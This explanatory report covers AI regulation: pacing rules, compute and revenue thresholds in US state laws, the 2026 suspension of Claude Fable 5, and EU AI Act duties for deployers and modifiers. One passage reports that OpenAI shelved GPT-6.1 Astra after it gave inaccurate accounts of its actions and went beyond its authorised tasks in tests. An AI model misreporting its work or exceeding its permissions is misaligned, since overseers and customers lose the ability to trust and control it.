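As a toy example, suppose an index measures how capable models are. The leaders stand at 100 and gain 15 points a year. A follower stands at 95 and improves at the same speed, so it is four months behind. If the leaders slow to 7.5 points a year and the follower doesn't, the five-point gap shrinks by 7.5 points a year and closes in eight months, when both stand at 105. What happens in the rest of the year depends on the rule.

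| Who has to slow to 7.5 points a year | Leaders after a year | Follower after a year | Follower's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 115 | 110 | 5 points behind |
| Every developer | 107.5 | 102.5 | 5 points behind |
| Only the companies that lead at the start | 107.5 | 110 | 2.5 points ahead |
| Any developer that has drawn level with the leaders | 107.5 | 107.5 | level |
| Any developer whose model has reached 100 | 107.5 | 105 | 2.5 points behind |

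Bellamy is right about a rule that slows every developer. The follower stays 5 points behind, but gaining 5 points now takes eight months instead of four, so it is eight months behind rather than four. He would be wrong about a rule that binds only today's leaders, because the follower would overtake them within the year.

That second rule is good for competition but bad for safety, because after eight months an unrestrained developer has a model as capable as the ones the law is holding back, and soon afterwards it has the most capable model. A capability rule prevents this because it also applies to the follower once its model reaches the threshold. With the threshold fixed at 100, the follower halves the gap in points but still reaches every level four months after the leaders. It is therefore hard to make a slowdown work without giving the leaders some protection.

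If a follower is L months behind and the leaders slow to a share s of its speed, it catches up after L ÷ (1 − s) months. If the leaders slowed to half the follower's speed, Bellamy's institute would catch up in a year, and the research institute, which is two years behind, would catch up in four. Neither prediction should influence the research institute's plans much.

The two fears could both come true if a US law slowed every American developer. American startups would stay as far behind the leaders as before, while Chinese companies not subject to the law caught up with both. Chinese state media see the plan as aimed at China, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes China Daily's complaint that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global".

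The example assumes that a follower can keep its pace when the leaders slow down. The follower may slow down too, because followers learn from the leaders' published research and models. Even if it matched the leaders' models, it might not win their customers. Frosst's point about distribution would still hold, since a firm that already works in ChatGPT has little reason to switch to a model that is only as good.

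### When a hosted model is suspended or shelved

A delayed release leaves customers without an improvement they were hoping for, while withdrawing a model they already use can stop their work. In 2026, Anthropic's customers lost access to a model they were using, and OpenAI's customers missed a release.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related but less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was cutting off every customer from both models because that was the only way to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available. Vercel, a platform that offered Fable 5 to its own customers, told them it didn't know "if or when" access would return, according to devtake's *Days after opening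 Fable 5 to the public*.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. Customers could not judge the dispute while it was going on. Access returned on 1 July, after 19 days. The model had been on sale for only three days before the order, so few customers can have come to depend on it. The same order six months after release would probably have done far more damage.

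The model also came back with an added classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which Anthropic acknowledged would flag more harmless coding work. Blocked requests went to the older Opus 4.8. BridgeMind, which runs its own coding tests, said that Fable 5's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*. Nobody has independently verified those figures, but a decline fits Anthropic's own account.

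Anthropic also planned to take Fable 5 out of ordinary subscriptions on 8 July and charge $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. After complaints, it gave subscribers until 12 July, as Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) reports. At those prices, $100 buys 5 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens. A coding agent that repeatedly rereads a large program could use that up quickly, and most of the small-business owners in the Goldman Sachs survey pay less than $100 a month for AI.

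Such an order can also create duties for customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* warns that a company may need its own controls if foreign employees or contractors can access an export-controlled model, even indirectly through an internal tool. The hypothetical software company could need such controls even if it employs only one foreign engineer.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but announced on 28 September that it wouldn't. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model gave inaccurate accounts of its actions in some tests and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* lists what customers missed, including better writing and more ability to finish complex jobs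 alone. Customers still had GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI had released two other GPT-6 models the week before the announcement, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

The software company probably benefited from this cancellation. A firm with live customer systems should not want an agent that exceeds its permissions and misreports its actions, and 60 people might not have found the fault before it did damage. The accountancy firm would have missed out on somewhat better drafts. A slowdown that mostly delays new models should therefore harm customers much less than one that lets a government recall models already in use. Advance notice would make a recall less disruptive, but a government that believed a model was dangerous would have good reason not to give any.

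### What a customer can do beforehand

The easiest precaution is for the organisation to test a substitute model on its own work in advance. In June an older Claude model would have been enough, because the order covered only the two newest. A model from a second supplier also protects against problems that affect everything the first supplier offers, such as an account dispute or a long outage. The accountancy firm could run a few dozen old letters and tax questions through both suppliers' models in an afternoon and keep the results.

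The same tasks can be used to test a suspended model when it returns. If a model normally gets 90% of its tasks right, chance alone moves its score on a set of 50 by about four percentage points, since √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.04. A test of that size would easily detect a fall like the one BridgeMind reported, but it could miss a fall of three points.

Agents need more care because a model can become unavailable in the middle of a task. When Fable 5 went offline, the programmer Simon Willison recorded one last successful request and then an error, devtake reports. If the software company's agent had been halfway through changing a customer's database, the database might have been left inconsistent. The company can avoid this by having the database undo any change that doesn't finish. It should also be wary of switching to a substitute automatically, since permissions that were safe for one model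 may not be safe for another. Until the company has tested the substitute, it could let the new model propose changes but not make them.

A manual procedure works only if staff can still carry it out. The accountancy firm's accountants read every letter and could write one themselves. The software company's engineers may lose practice if the agent handles every routine release, so they could do one release by hand each month. Neither firm should promise its clients a feature that depends on an unreleased model.

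## Size and compute thresholds in US proposals and state laws

US frontier AI rules impose legal duties only on organisations that exceed certain numerical thresholds, mainly for how much compute they used to train a model and how much money they make or spend. Three states have set these thresholds so high that few organisations meet them. Anthropic has proposed a lower compute threshold and a different financial test.

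### Anthropic's proposed thresholds

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, which accompanied Amodei's June essay, Anthropic (2026) asks governments to regulate only developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. To be covered, a developer must also earn more than $500 million a year from AI, a figure that would rise with inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

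A covered developer would have to publish and follow a safety framework, name the officer responsible for it, and certify every year that it had complied. It would test its models for the four dangers in Amodei's essay and publish a risk report at least every six months. A substantially more capable model would also need a system card describing its tests, abilities and limits. The developer would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights.

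Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would also have to hire an evaluator with no financial stake in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, examine the most capable models and publish a review, including any disagreement with the company's conclusions. The framework requires a security programme that protects the model weights against outsiders and employees.

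Anthropic is less definite about who should be able to stop a dangerous model, and lists several options. An agency could fine the developer, forbid further releases until the developer corrects a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. In one version, the agency would first have to go to court. That would give customers more warning than they had when Fable 5 went offline, though the framework allows faster provisional measures when a catastrophe is imminent.

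None of these duties applies to an organisation that only uses AI. The second part of the framework, on preparing society for attacks, includes support for critical-infrastructure operators that are short of resources, as The Decoder notes. A small water company could therefore get help with its cyber defences without taking on any of a developer's duties.

A government agency would review the criteria for coverage at least once a year. Anthropic says the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense over time.

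### How much computing the thresholds represent

At an estimated six operations per parameter per training token, ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than these thresholds. Fine-tuning a model of 8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Training a model of 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The costs below assume the same GPU speed and $2.50 hourly price as before.

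| Training job | Compute (FLOP) | Cost of GPU time | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning 8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | about $8 | no | no |
| The research institute's model | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | about $11 million | no | no |
| 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | about $66 million | yes | no |

At that speed, the university's eight-GPU server could finish the fine-tuning job in 25 minutes. It would have to repeat the job about 21 million times to use 10²⁶ FLOP. The research institute would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP with a run 1.6 times as large as its present one, but its 2,000 GPUs would need almost four years to reach 10²⁶.

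At the same price, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $17 million and one of 10²⁶ FLOP about $174 million. Many organisations could afford the smaller run, so Anthropic's proposal relies mainly on the money test to exclude smaller developers. A 10²⁶ FLOP threshold excludes most of them by itself.

The rule of thumb has limits. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and only those count. Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from their scores, takes extra computing to generate the attempts. A developer close to a legal threshold would therefore need to measure its computing directly, but the rough estimate is good enough for the jobs in the table.

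### Three state laws on one template

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations. Anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

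New York adopted almost the same definitions when it amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The table's Illinois details come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version that predates final passage.

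| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute test | over 10²⁶ operations | over 10²⁶ operations | over 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue test for the heavier duties | over $500 million | $500 million | over $500 million |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Duties of every frontier developer, whatever its revenue | basic transparency report; incident reports within 15 days; no misleading statements about catastrophic risk; whistleblower protection | basic transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours; no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | as in California, but incident reports within 72 hours |
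| Extra duties above the revenue line | published safety framework; summaries of risk assessments, including for internal use | as in California, plus registration and a share of the regulator's costs | as in New York, plus a yearly independent audit |
| Highest civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
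| Source | AGORA | Davis Wright Tremaine | Illinois General Assembly; Davis Wright Tremaine |

In all three states, a frontier developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Frontier developers below the revenue line have light duties. A basic transparency report, most of which would fit on one web page, gives the developer's website and contact details and the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions. In California and Illinois, the civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that failed to report an incident would break the law without facing the fine. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* also describes the New York attorney general's lawsuits as directed at large frontier developers.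 California's whistleblower protection is an exception, because staff responsible for addressing safety incidents can sue even a smaller frontier developer that retaliates against them.

The earlier, December 2025 version of New York's law would have covered some smaller models made by distillation, according to a client alert on JD Supra, a legal analysis site. In distillation, a developer uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The threshold for the smaller model was a computing cost of $5 million. The research institute's $11 million model might have met that definition if it had been trained on a frontier model's answers. The amended definition depends on training compute.

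The amendment also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million to $1 million and from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*. This fits a broader pattern described in *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, which found that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones close to existing industry practice became law.

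The three state laws test a developer's revenue, while Anthropic's framework tests its spending on AI research, which better covers developers with ample resources but no income yet. If a startup with no sales spent $1.5 billion of its investors' money a year on AI research and trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the state laws would give it only the light duties, while Anthropic's framework would cover it in full. If a supermarket chain trained the same model for its own use, its grocery sales would make it a large frontier developer under the state laws, but Anthropic's framework would not cover it unless it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

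### The four institutions under the state laws

None of the four invented institutions is a frontier developer. The accountancy firm and the software company train no models, and Davis Wright Tremaine confirms that New York's law does not cover companies that only use, license, host or build applications on other developers' models.

The California and Illinois statutes define "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party, which is what a supplier does. A hospital that uses a rented model therefore doesn't "deploy" it under these laws, even though it would ordinarily be called a deployer.

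The statutes' definition of catastrophic risk would also exclude most accidents at either firm. The risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without human oversight or help with a biological weapon. If the software company's agent deleted its customers' databases and caused $5 million in losses, the damage would be far below the $1 billion threshold. The customers would have to rely on their contracts and ordinary liability law.

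California adds the original training run to any later fine-tuning when it counts a model's compute. If the university downloads a model whose developer used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and fine-tunes it on its own server, the result is arguably still a frontier model. But the university is probably not a frontier developer, because California's definition refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and the university has used almost none. Illinois's definition lacks that phrase but still refers to whoever trains a model with compute above the threshold, so the university is probably outside it too.

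A drafting slip in the engrossed Illinois text adds some doubt. One clause sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without filing a disclosure statement, but the text never defines that term. A university that runs downloaded frontier weights does operate a model, but it would have a good defence because only large frontier developers have to file the statement.

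New York's RAISE Act further protects universities by exempting academic research, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The New York State Senate bill defines a "person" as an individual, a business or another nongovernmental organisation, and Illinois uses nearly the same words. A state university or government laboratory could therefore argue that neither law covers it, even if it trained a frontier model.

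None of the three laws covers the research institute at 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If it trained a model with 16 times as much compute, it would have to publish the short transparency report and report incidents. It would not need a safety framework or an audit as long as its revenue stayed below $500 million.

Organisations that the laws don't cover can still use them. The accountancy firm can check a supplier's transparency report to see whether the model's intended uses include work like its own. All three states let members of the public report critical safety incidents through the same channel as developers, so a deployer that sees one can report it without waiting for its supplier. From 2028 Illinois will also require large developers to publish redacted audit reports. These audits check whether a developer meets its obligations, so a hospital can learn little from them about whether a model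 summarises patient records correctly.

### Colorado's law began with the decision

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, enacted in 2024, had no compute threshold. It covered AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a person in areas such as jobs, education, loans, housing, insurance and health care. The law could therefore cover an old, simple model but not a frontier model that only drafted letters.

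The law placed duties on both developers and deployers. A deployer had to take reasonable care to prevent unlawful discrimination, run a risk-management programme, assess the system's impact every year and tell people when it used the system to make decisions about them. Someone who received an unfavourable decision could ask for the reasons and appeal, with human review where feasible.

A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time staff did not need a risk-management programme or its own impact assessment, as long as it used the system for the purposes the developer had disclosed, did not train it on its own data, and gave consumers any impact assessment the developer had made. It still had to use reasonable care and provide the required notices.

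If the accountancy firm, with its 40 staff, had used a rented system to rank job applicants, it would have been a covered deployer with the lighter duties. The software company, with 60 staff, would have been too large for the lighter duties if it had done the same, though its coding agent makes no consequential decisions. A university that used AI to choose students would have owed the full set of duties, however little computing it used. The accountancy firm would no longer have qualified for the lighter duties if it had fine-tuned the system on its past hiring decisions, because the developer's assessment might no longer describe the altered system.

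This design fits small institutions better than an all-or-nothing exemption. It lets a small firm rely on the developer's paperwork but requires the firm to treat applicants with care. Headcount is still a poor measure of how many people a system affects, since a letting agency with 12 staff might use one to screen thousands of tenants a year.

In August 2025, Colorado's legislators failed to agree on changes to the law's content and postponed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. The dispute over its content continued, so the 2024 text is useful as an example of how a law can treat small deployers, but a firm in Colorado needs the current statute to find out its obligations.

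### Should the law cover companies or models?

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) extend the idea behind the revenue test in the state laws. They argue that a frontier law should apply to large AI developers as companies, and that features of a model or its use should matter much less. Coverage could depend on a developer's total annual spending on AI research or on computing.

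Their case against a model-based trigger starts with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that never became law. It originally covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. As computing gets cheaper, more ordinary models pass a fixed threshold, so a later version covered only models that also cost at least $100 million to train. At the speed assumed above, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost less than that once the price of a GPU-hour fell below about $1.44. The cost test would then start to exclude models that the compute test covered.

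Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that a system's abilities depend on more than its training, because developers combine several models with other software, known as scaffolding, and use more computing power when the system runs. Some dangers, such as an employee sabotaging a company's safety systems or leaking its training methods, don't come from any one model. A regulator that supervises the company can look at all of these together, much as financial regulators supervise a bank whose products keep changing.

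Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules on uses can be at least as burdensome as rules on models. The burden falls first on the organisations that use AI, and may discourage them from adopting it. This is a reason to spare small deployers, and it fits the German survey in which firms named unclear legal consequences as an obstacle more often than cost. But Ball and Ramakrishnan set aside systems that do one task, such as processing insurance claims, so their argument doesn't settle what a law like Colorado's should require when such a system denies a claim.

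Size and compute thresholds can exclude a small company that has a dangerous model. Suppose a startup with 30 staff finds a better training method and, with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and about $35 million of GPU time, builds a model that can help someone make a biological weapon. The state laws would not cover the model because its training used too little compute. Anthropic's thresholds would not cover it because the startup earns and spends too little, and neither would a law that applied only to large companies. California's legislators included a finding in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future and may require further legislation.

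Ball and Ramakrishnan write that frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and that only five to ten US companies build them. If so, a new danger will usually appear first at a large company, giving others some warning before smaller developers can reproduce it. The warning will be shorter if capability spreads quickly below the thresholds, especially through open-weight models.

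How serious the gap is also depends on the law's purpose. Ball and Ramakrishnan see the main task of a frontier law, at least for now, as helping policymakers and the public understand the risks. SB 53 has a similar aim. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), it is meant to produce evidence for later policy. Such a law loses little by leaving out small developers, as long as new dangers appear at large ones first. A law that lets a regulator block dangerous models loses much more, because the startup's weapon-capable model would do as much harm as the same model from a large company.

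A capability test with no financial condition would close the gap, but developers would have to test their models just to find out whether the law applied to them. A compromise would require a short screening test above a modest compute threshold, and full duties only for models that showed a dangerous capability. If the threshold were 10²⁵ FLOP, the startup would have to run the test, but the research institute would not at its present scale.

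If the danger comes partly from scaffolding, the software around a model, then company-based regulation can miss whoever builds that software. The builder may be a company like the 60-person software firm, which gives its agent permission to change live systems. A law that covers only large developers can require them to offer safer tools, but it cannot make the software firm set those permissions sensibly.

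### Pacing rules without a size threshold

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four ways for the US government to slow AI development. It is mostly concerned with frontier companies but specifies no minimum size, so legislators could also apply its rules to small developers. Two of the rules would work very differently if they did.

One option, meant to slow the leading companies, would require a company to use, for example, at least 70% of its computing to run models for outside customers and 25% for safety research that it mostly publishes. A frontier company with millions of users could comply and keep earning money. The research institute, which has few customers, would have to find enough to use 1,400 of its 2,000 GPUs and put another 500 into safety research. Its three-month training run would take five years on the remaining 100, which would practically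 stop its development work.

Another option would allow only AI models that finished training at least nine months earlier to help with AI research and development. If this applied to everyone, a university researcher could not ask the newest hosted model for help with a fine-tuning program, but the accountancy firm could still use it to draft letters. The AI Futures Project expects that companies would then release models to the public before using them for their own AI research. Customers would be among the first to rely on a new model for difficult work, so the software company would have another reason to test it before granting it permissions.

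The other two options are a temporary pause on improving frontier models and a cap on the risk a company may create, as estimated by outside assessors. Of the four options, the risk cap best accommodates developers of different sizes, because a developer whose models pose little danger would have little to change. That developer would still have to pay for the assessors, and the AI Futures Project proposes several for each company.

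### Who could move the lines

California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and of the two kinds of developer. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Both considerations favour thresholds based on compute and revenue over those based on capability. The department can only advise, so a change would need new legislation. Ziosi still lists which companies to cover among the choices California faces in putting the law into practice.

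If better training methods halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, the research institute could match today's model at the 10²⁶ threshold in about four years without a larger training run. If the compute needed fell to a third every year, it would take about two and a half years. The law would not cover the institute in either case. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, reported an outside estimate that only a few models had passed 10²⁶. Future models of similar ability may fall below that threshold.

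Congress could replace the state thresholds. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan put forward a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026, around the time OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework. According to CSIS, the federal government says it wants a national framework that can override differing state laws. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws they consider too burdensome, and Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the California and New York laws could be prime targets.

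Anthropic wants Congress to override state law only if the federal rules are at least as strong as Anthropic's framework, and only for the specific functions those rules cover. State liability law would stay in force, so a customer could still sue a developer that had complied with every federal rule.

A federal law with Anthropic's thresholds would not cover any of the four institutions. The financial threshold would matter most to the research institute. If Congress adopted the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold without the financial one, the institute would face the full set of duties if training its next model took more than about $17 million of GPU time.

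## The EU AI Act: duties for deployers and for those who modify models

The EU AI Act combines two approaches that US states have mostly kept separate. Like California's law, it sets a compute threshold for the most powerful models, but it has no revenue test. Like Colorado's 2024 law, it also regulates particular uses of AI, even when the model is weak. The company that trained a model, a university that fine-tunes it and an employer that uses it to choose staff therefore have different duties.

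An organisation is a "provider" under the Act if it develops a model or an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A system is a finished product with a model inside it, so a language model and a recruitment program that relies on it can have different providers. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes model providers, fine-tuners, integrators (who build models into products) and deployers.

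### Providers of general-purpose models

The European Commission (2025) issued guidelines on this part of the Act, with an annex on estimating training compute. According to the Commission's summary, the guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The provider of such a model must document it, summarise its training data and have a copyright policy.

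The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* explains that this covers harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights that could spread widely through products that use the model. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing this risk, and the provider of a model above it can argue that its model is an exception.

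In a September 2026 article, Huijts, a lawyer at Geradin Partners, lists the duties that follow from the presumption. The provider must evaluate the model, try to make it misbehave (adversarial testing), reduce the risks, report incidents, protect the model against cyberattacks and notify the Commission.

These thresholds affect the research institute more than the American ones do, because its training run of 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP is 63 times the EU's lower threshold. If the institute put the model on the European market, it would have to provide the basic documentation, though a free and open-source licence would remove some of the paperwork. If the run exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, the institute would also have to meet the systemic-risk duties, regardless of its revenue.

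### How much fine-tuning makes a new provider

Fine-tuning rarely turns an organisation into a model provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this happens only when the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. According to the law firm Freshfields, an organisation becomes a provider when it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the Commission assumes such a change above the one-third threshold.

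The compute estimate multiplies both training runs by the same six operations and the same number of parameters. If the fine-tuning adjusts the whole model, the test comes down to a ratio of tokens:

modification compute ÷ original compute = fine-tuning tokens ÷ original training tokens

The university fine-tunes on 100 million tokens, 1/150,000 of the 15 trillion used to train the original model. It would become a provider only if it used more than 5 trillion tokens, 50,000 times as many, which would take its eight-GPU server about 21 years.

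According to Freshfields, a fixed threshold applies if a modifier doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models. The university's server could reach the lower threshold, about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, in four months. The university should therefore choose a model whose developer publishes the number of parameters and training tokens, and record both.

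According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a modifier that passes the threshold only has to document its own changes and the data it added for most models. If the original model has systemic risk, however, the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

The one-third test suits a small organisation because it is easy to apply before training starts. But it measures only the compute used to modify a model, and a few hours of fine-tuning can be enough to weaken a model's refusals. The university could make its model noticeably more dangerous while staying far below the threshold.

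### What the deployer of a high-risk system must do

The Act's strictest rules for deployers concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. Certain regulated products and their safety components, such as some medical devices, also count as high-risk. Listed systems that pose no significant risk are excepted, unless they profile people. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that an open-source licence doesn't exempt a high-risk system.

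Suppose the 60-person software company buys a tool that ranks job applicants. *Article 26*, on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, sets out the company's duties.

The company has to use the tool according to the provider's instructions. If the instructions limit the tool to applications in English, the company can't machine-translate German applications and then put them through it.

The people who oversee the tool need competence, training, authority and support. A junior recruiter who isn't allowed to overrule the tool's ranking would not meet this requirement.

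**Input data.** The company must ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. It may breach this duty if it gives the tool its current engineers' CVs as examples of good candidates and nearly all of those engineers are men.

**Monitoring and incidents.** The company must monitor the tool's performance. If it has reason to think the tool endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the tool and inform the provider or distributor and the authority. After a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination against applicants may count.

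The company must keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months, but only those under its control. The supplier of a hosted tool may hold most of the logs.

An employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system in the workplace. A separate rule requires it to tell anyone about whom the system makes or helps make a decision, including job applicants who don't already work there.

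The company must also cooperate with the authorities and, if data protection law requires an impact assessment, use the provider's information to prepare it. A public authority must also register its use of the system and may not use one that is missing from the EU database.

Some deployers must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* applies this duty to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems. The assessment describes how and how often the deployer will use the system, whom it may harm and how, who will oversee it, and what happens if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The deployer sends the results to the authority.

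The software company does not have to carry out such an assessment, but a town council that bought the same tool would. The council could reuse an earlier assessment of a similar case or one from the provider. The duties in both articles depend on the use and the kind of organisation, and neither article exempts small organisations.

### When a deployer becomes the provider

A deployer can also become the provider of a high-risk system, with much heavier duties. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* names three ways this can happen:

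- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract can allocate the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

None of these depends on compute. If the university turned its fine-tuned model into a tool for selecting students, it would be the provider of a high-risk system, even though its training run was 50,000 times below the threshold for being the provider of a model.

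The change-of-purpose rule could apply to organisations that have built nothing. If an accountant pasted 30 CVs into the firm's general chatbot and asked it to rank them, the firm would arguably have given a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose. A strict authority could then expect the firm to manage risks, write technical documentation, run a quality management system and assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. A 40-person firm could hardly do that for a chatbot it rents. Its practical options are to forbid such use or buy a tool whose provider has already done this work.

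The original provider must give the new provider documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot supplier can include that restriction in its terms of service, and the accountancy firm would then have a provider's duties without the information it needs to fulfil them.

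CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) observes that actual supply chains are often far more complex than the Act's fixed roles. For example, a consultancy might fine-tune a downloaded model for the university, a cloud company might run it, and the admissions office might later start using it to rank candidates. That new use could change everyone's duties even if the model stays the same, so the university should settle in the contract who supplies documentation and who keeps logs.

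### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. The amendment took effect on 27 July, less than a week before many of these rules were originally due to apply, according to *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) by the industry group ACT.

The rules for Annex III uses, such as recruitment, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for regulated products now start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The Omnibus did not postpone the duties of general-purpose model providers, which have applied since August 2025.

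Systems already on the market at the new dates, and their users, are also exempt unless the systems' design changes significantly afterwards. The software company could therefore buy an old screening tool in 2028 and owe none of the high-risk duties, as long as the provider first sold that type and model before December 2027 and has not significantly redesigned it since. For systems that public authorities use, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. The exemption spares companies from rebuilding old products, but it also gives them a reason to keep old tools, which may be no fairer to applicants than new ones.

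Every provider and deployer must support AI literacy, meaning staff's ability to use AI sensibly, even if its systems aren't high-risk. Previously, they had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. The amended text (Council of the EU, 2026) requires only that they take measures to support its development, and they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The accountancy firm could probably comply by holding a short training session on checking a model's work and protecting clients' data.

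The Omnibus also extends relief for SMEs to a new group, small mid-caps (SMCs). It takes its size limits from two Commission recommendations. An SME has fewer than 250 staff, and either a turnover of no more than €50 million or a balance sheet of no more than €43 million. An SMC is too large to be an SME but has fewer than 750 staff, and either a turnover of no more than €150 million or a balance sheet of no more than €129 million. A public hospital usually can't count as an SME even if it meets the size limits, because the definition normally excludes enterprises in which public bodies control 25% or more.

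SMEs and SMCs can use a simplified form for technical documentation, and their quality management need only be proportionate to their size. SMEs with no partner or linked companies can also comply with parts of the quality management rules in a simplified way, which only microenterprises could do before. These changes help small providers. Small deployers get more time and a lighter literacy duty, but the Omnibus did not change Article 26.

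artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* gives the maximum fines. Breaching a deployer's duties can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and a prohibited practice, such as using AI to infer employees' emotions without a medical or safety reason, up to €35 million or 7%. For a large company the higher figure is the limit. For an SME the lower one always is, while an SMC gets the lower limit for breaches of a deployer's duties but not for prohibited practices. The following companies are invented:

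| Company | Annual turnover | Maximum for breaching a deployer's duties | Maximum for a prohibited practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SME with 60 staff | €8 million | €240,000 | €560,000 |
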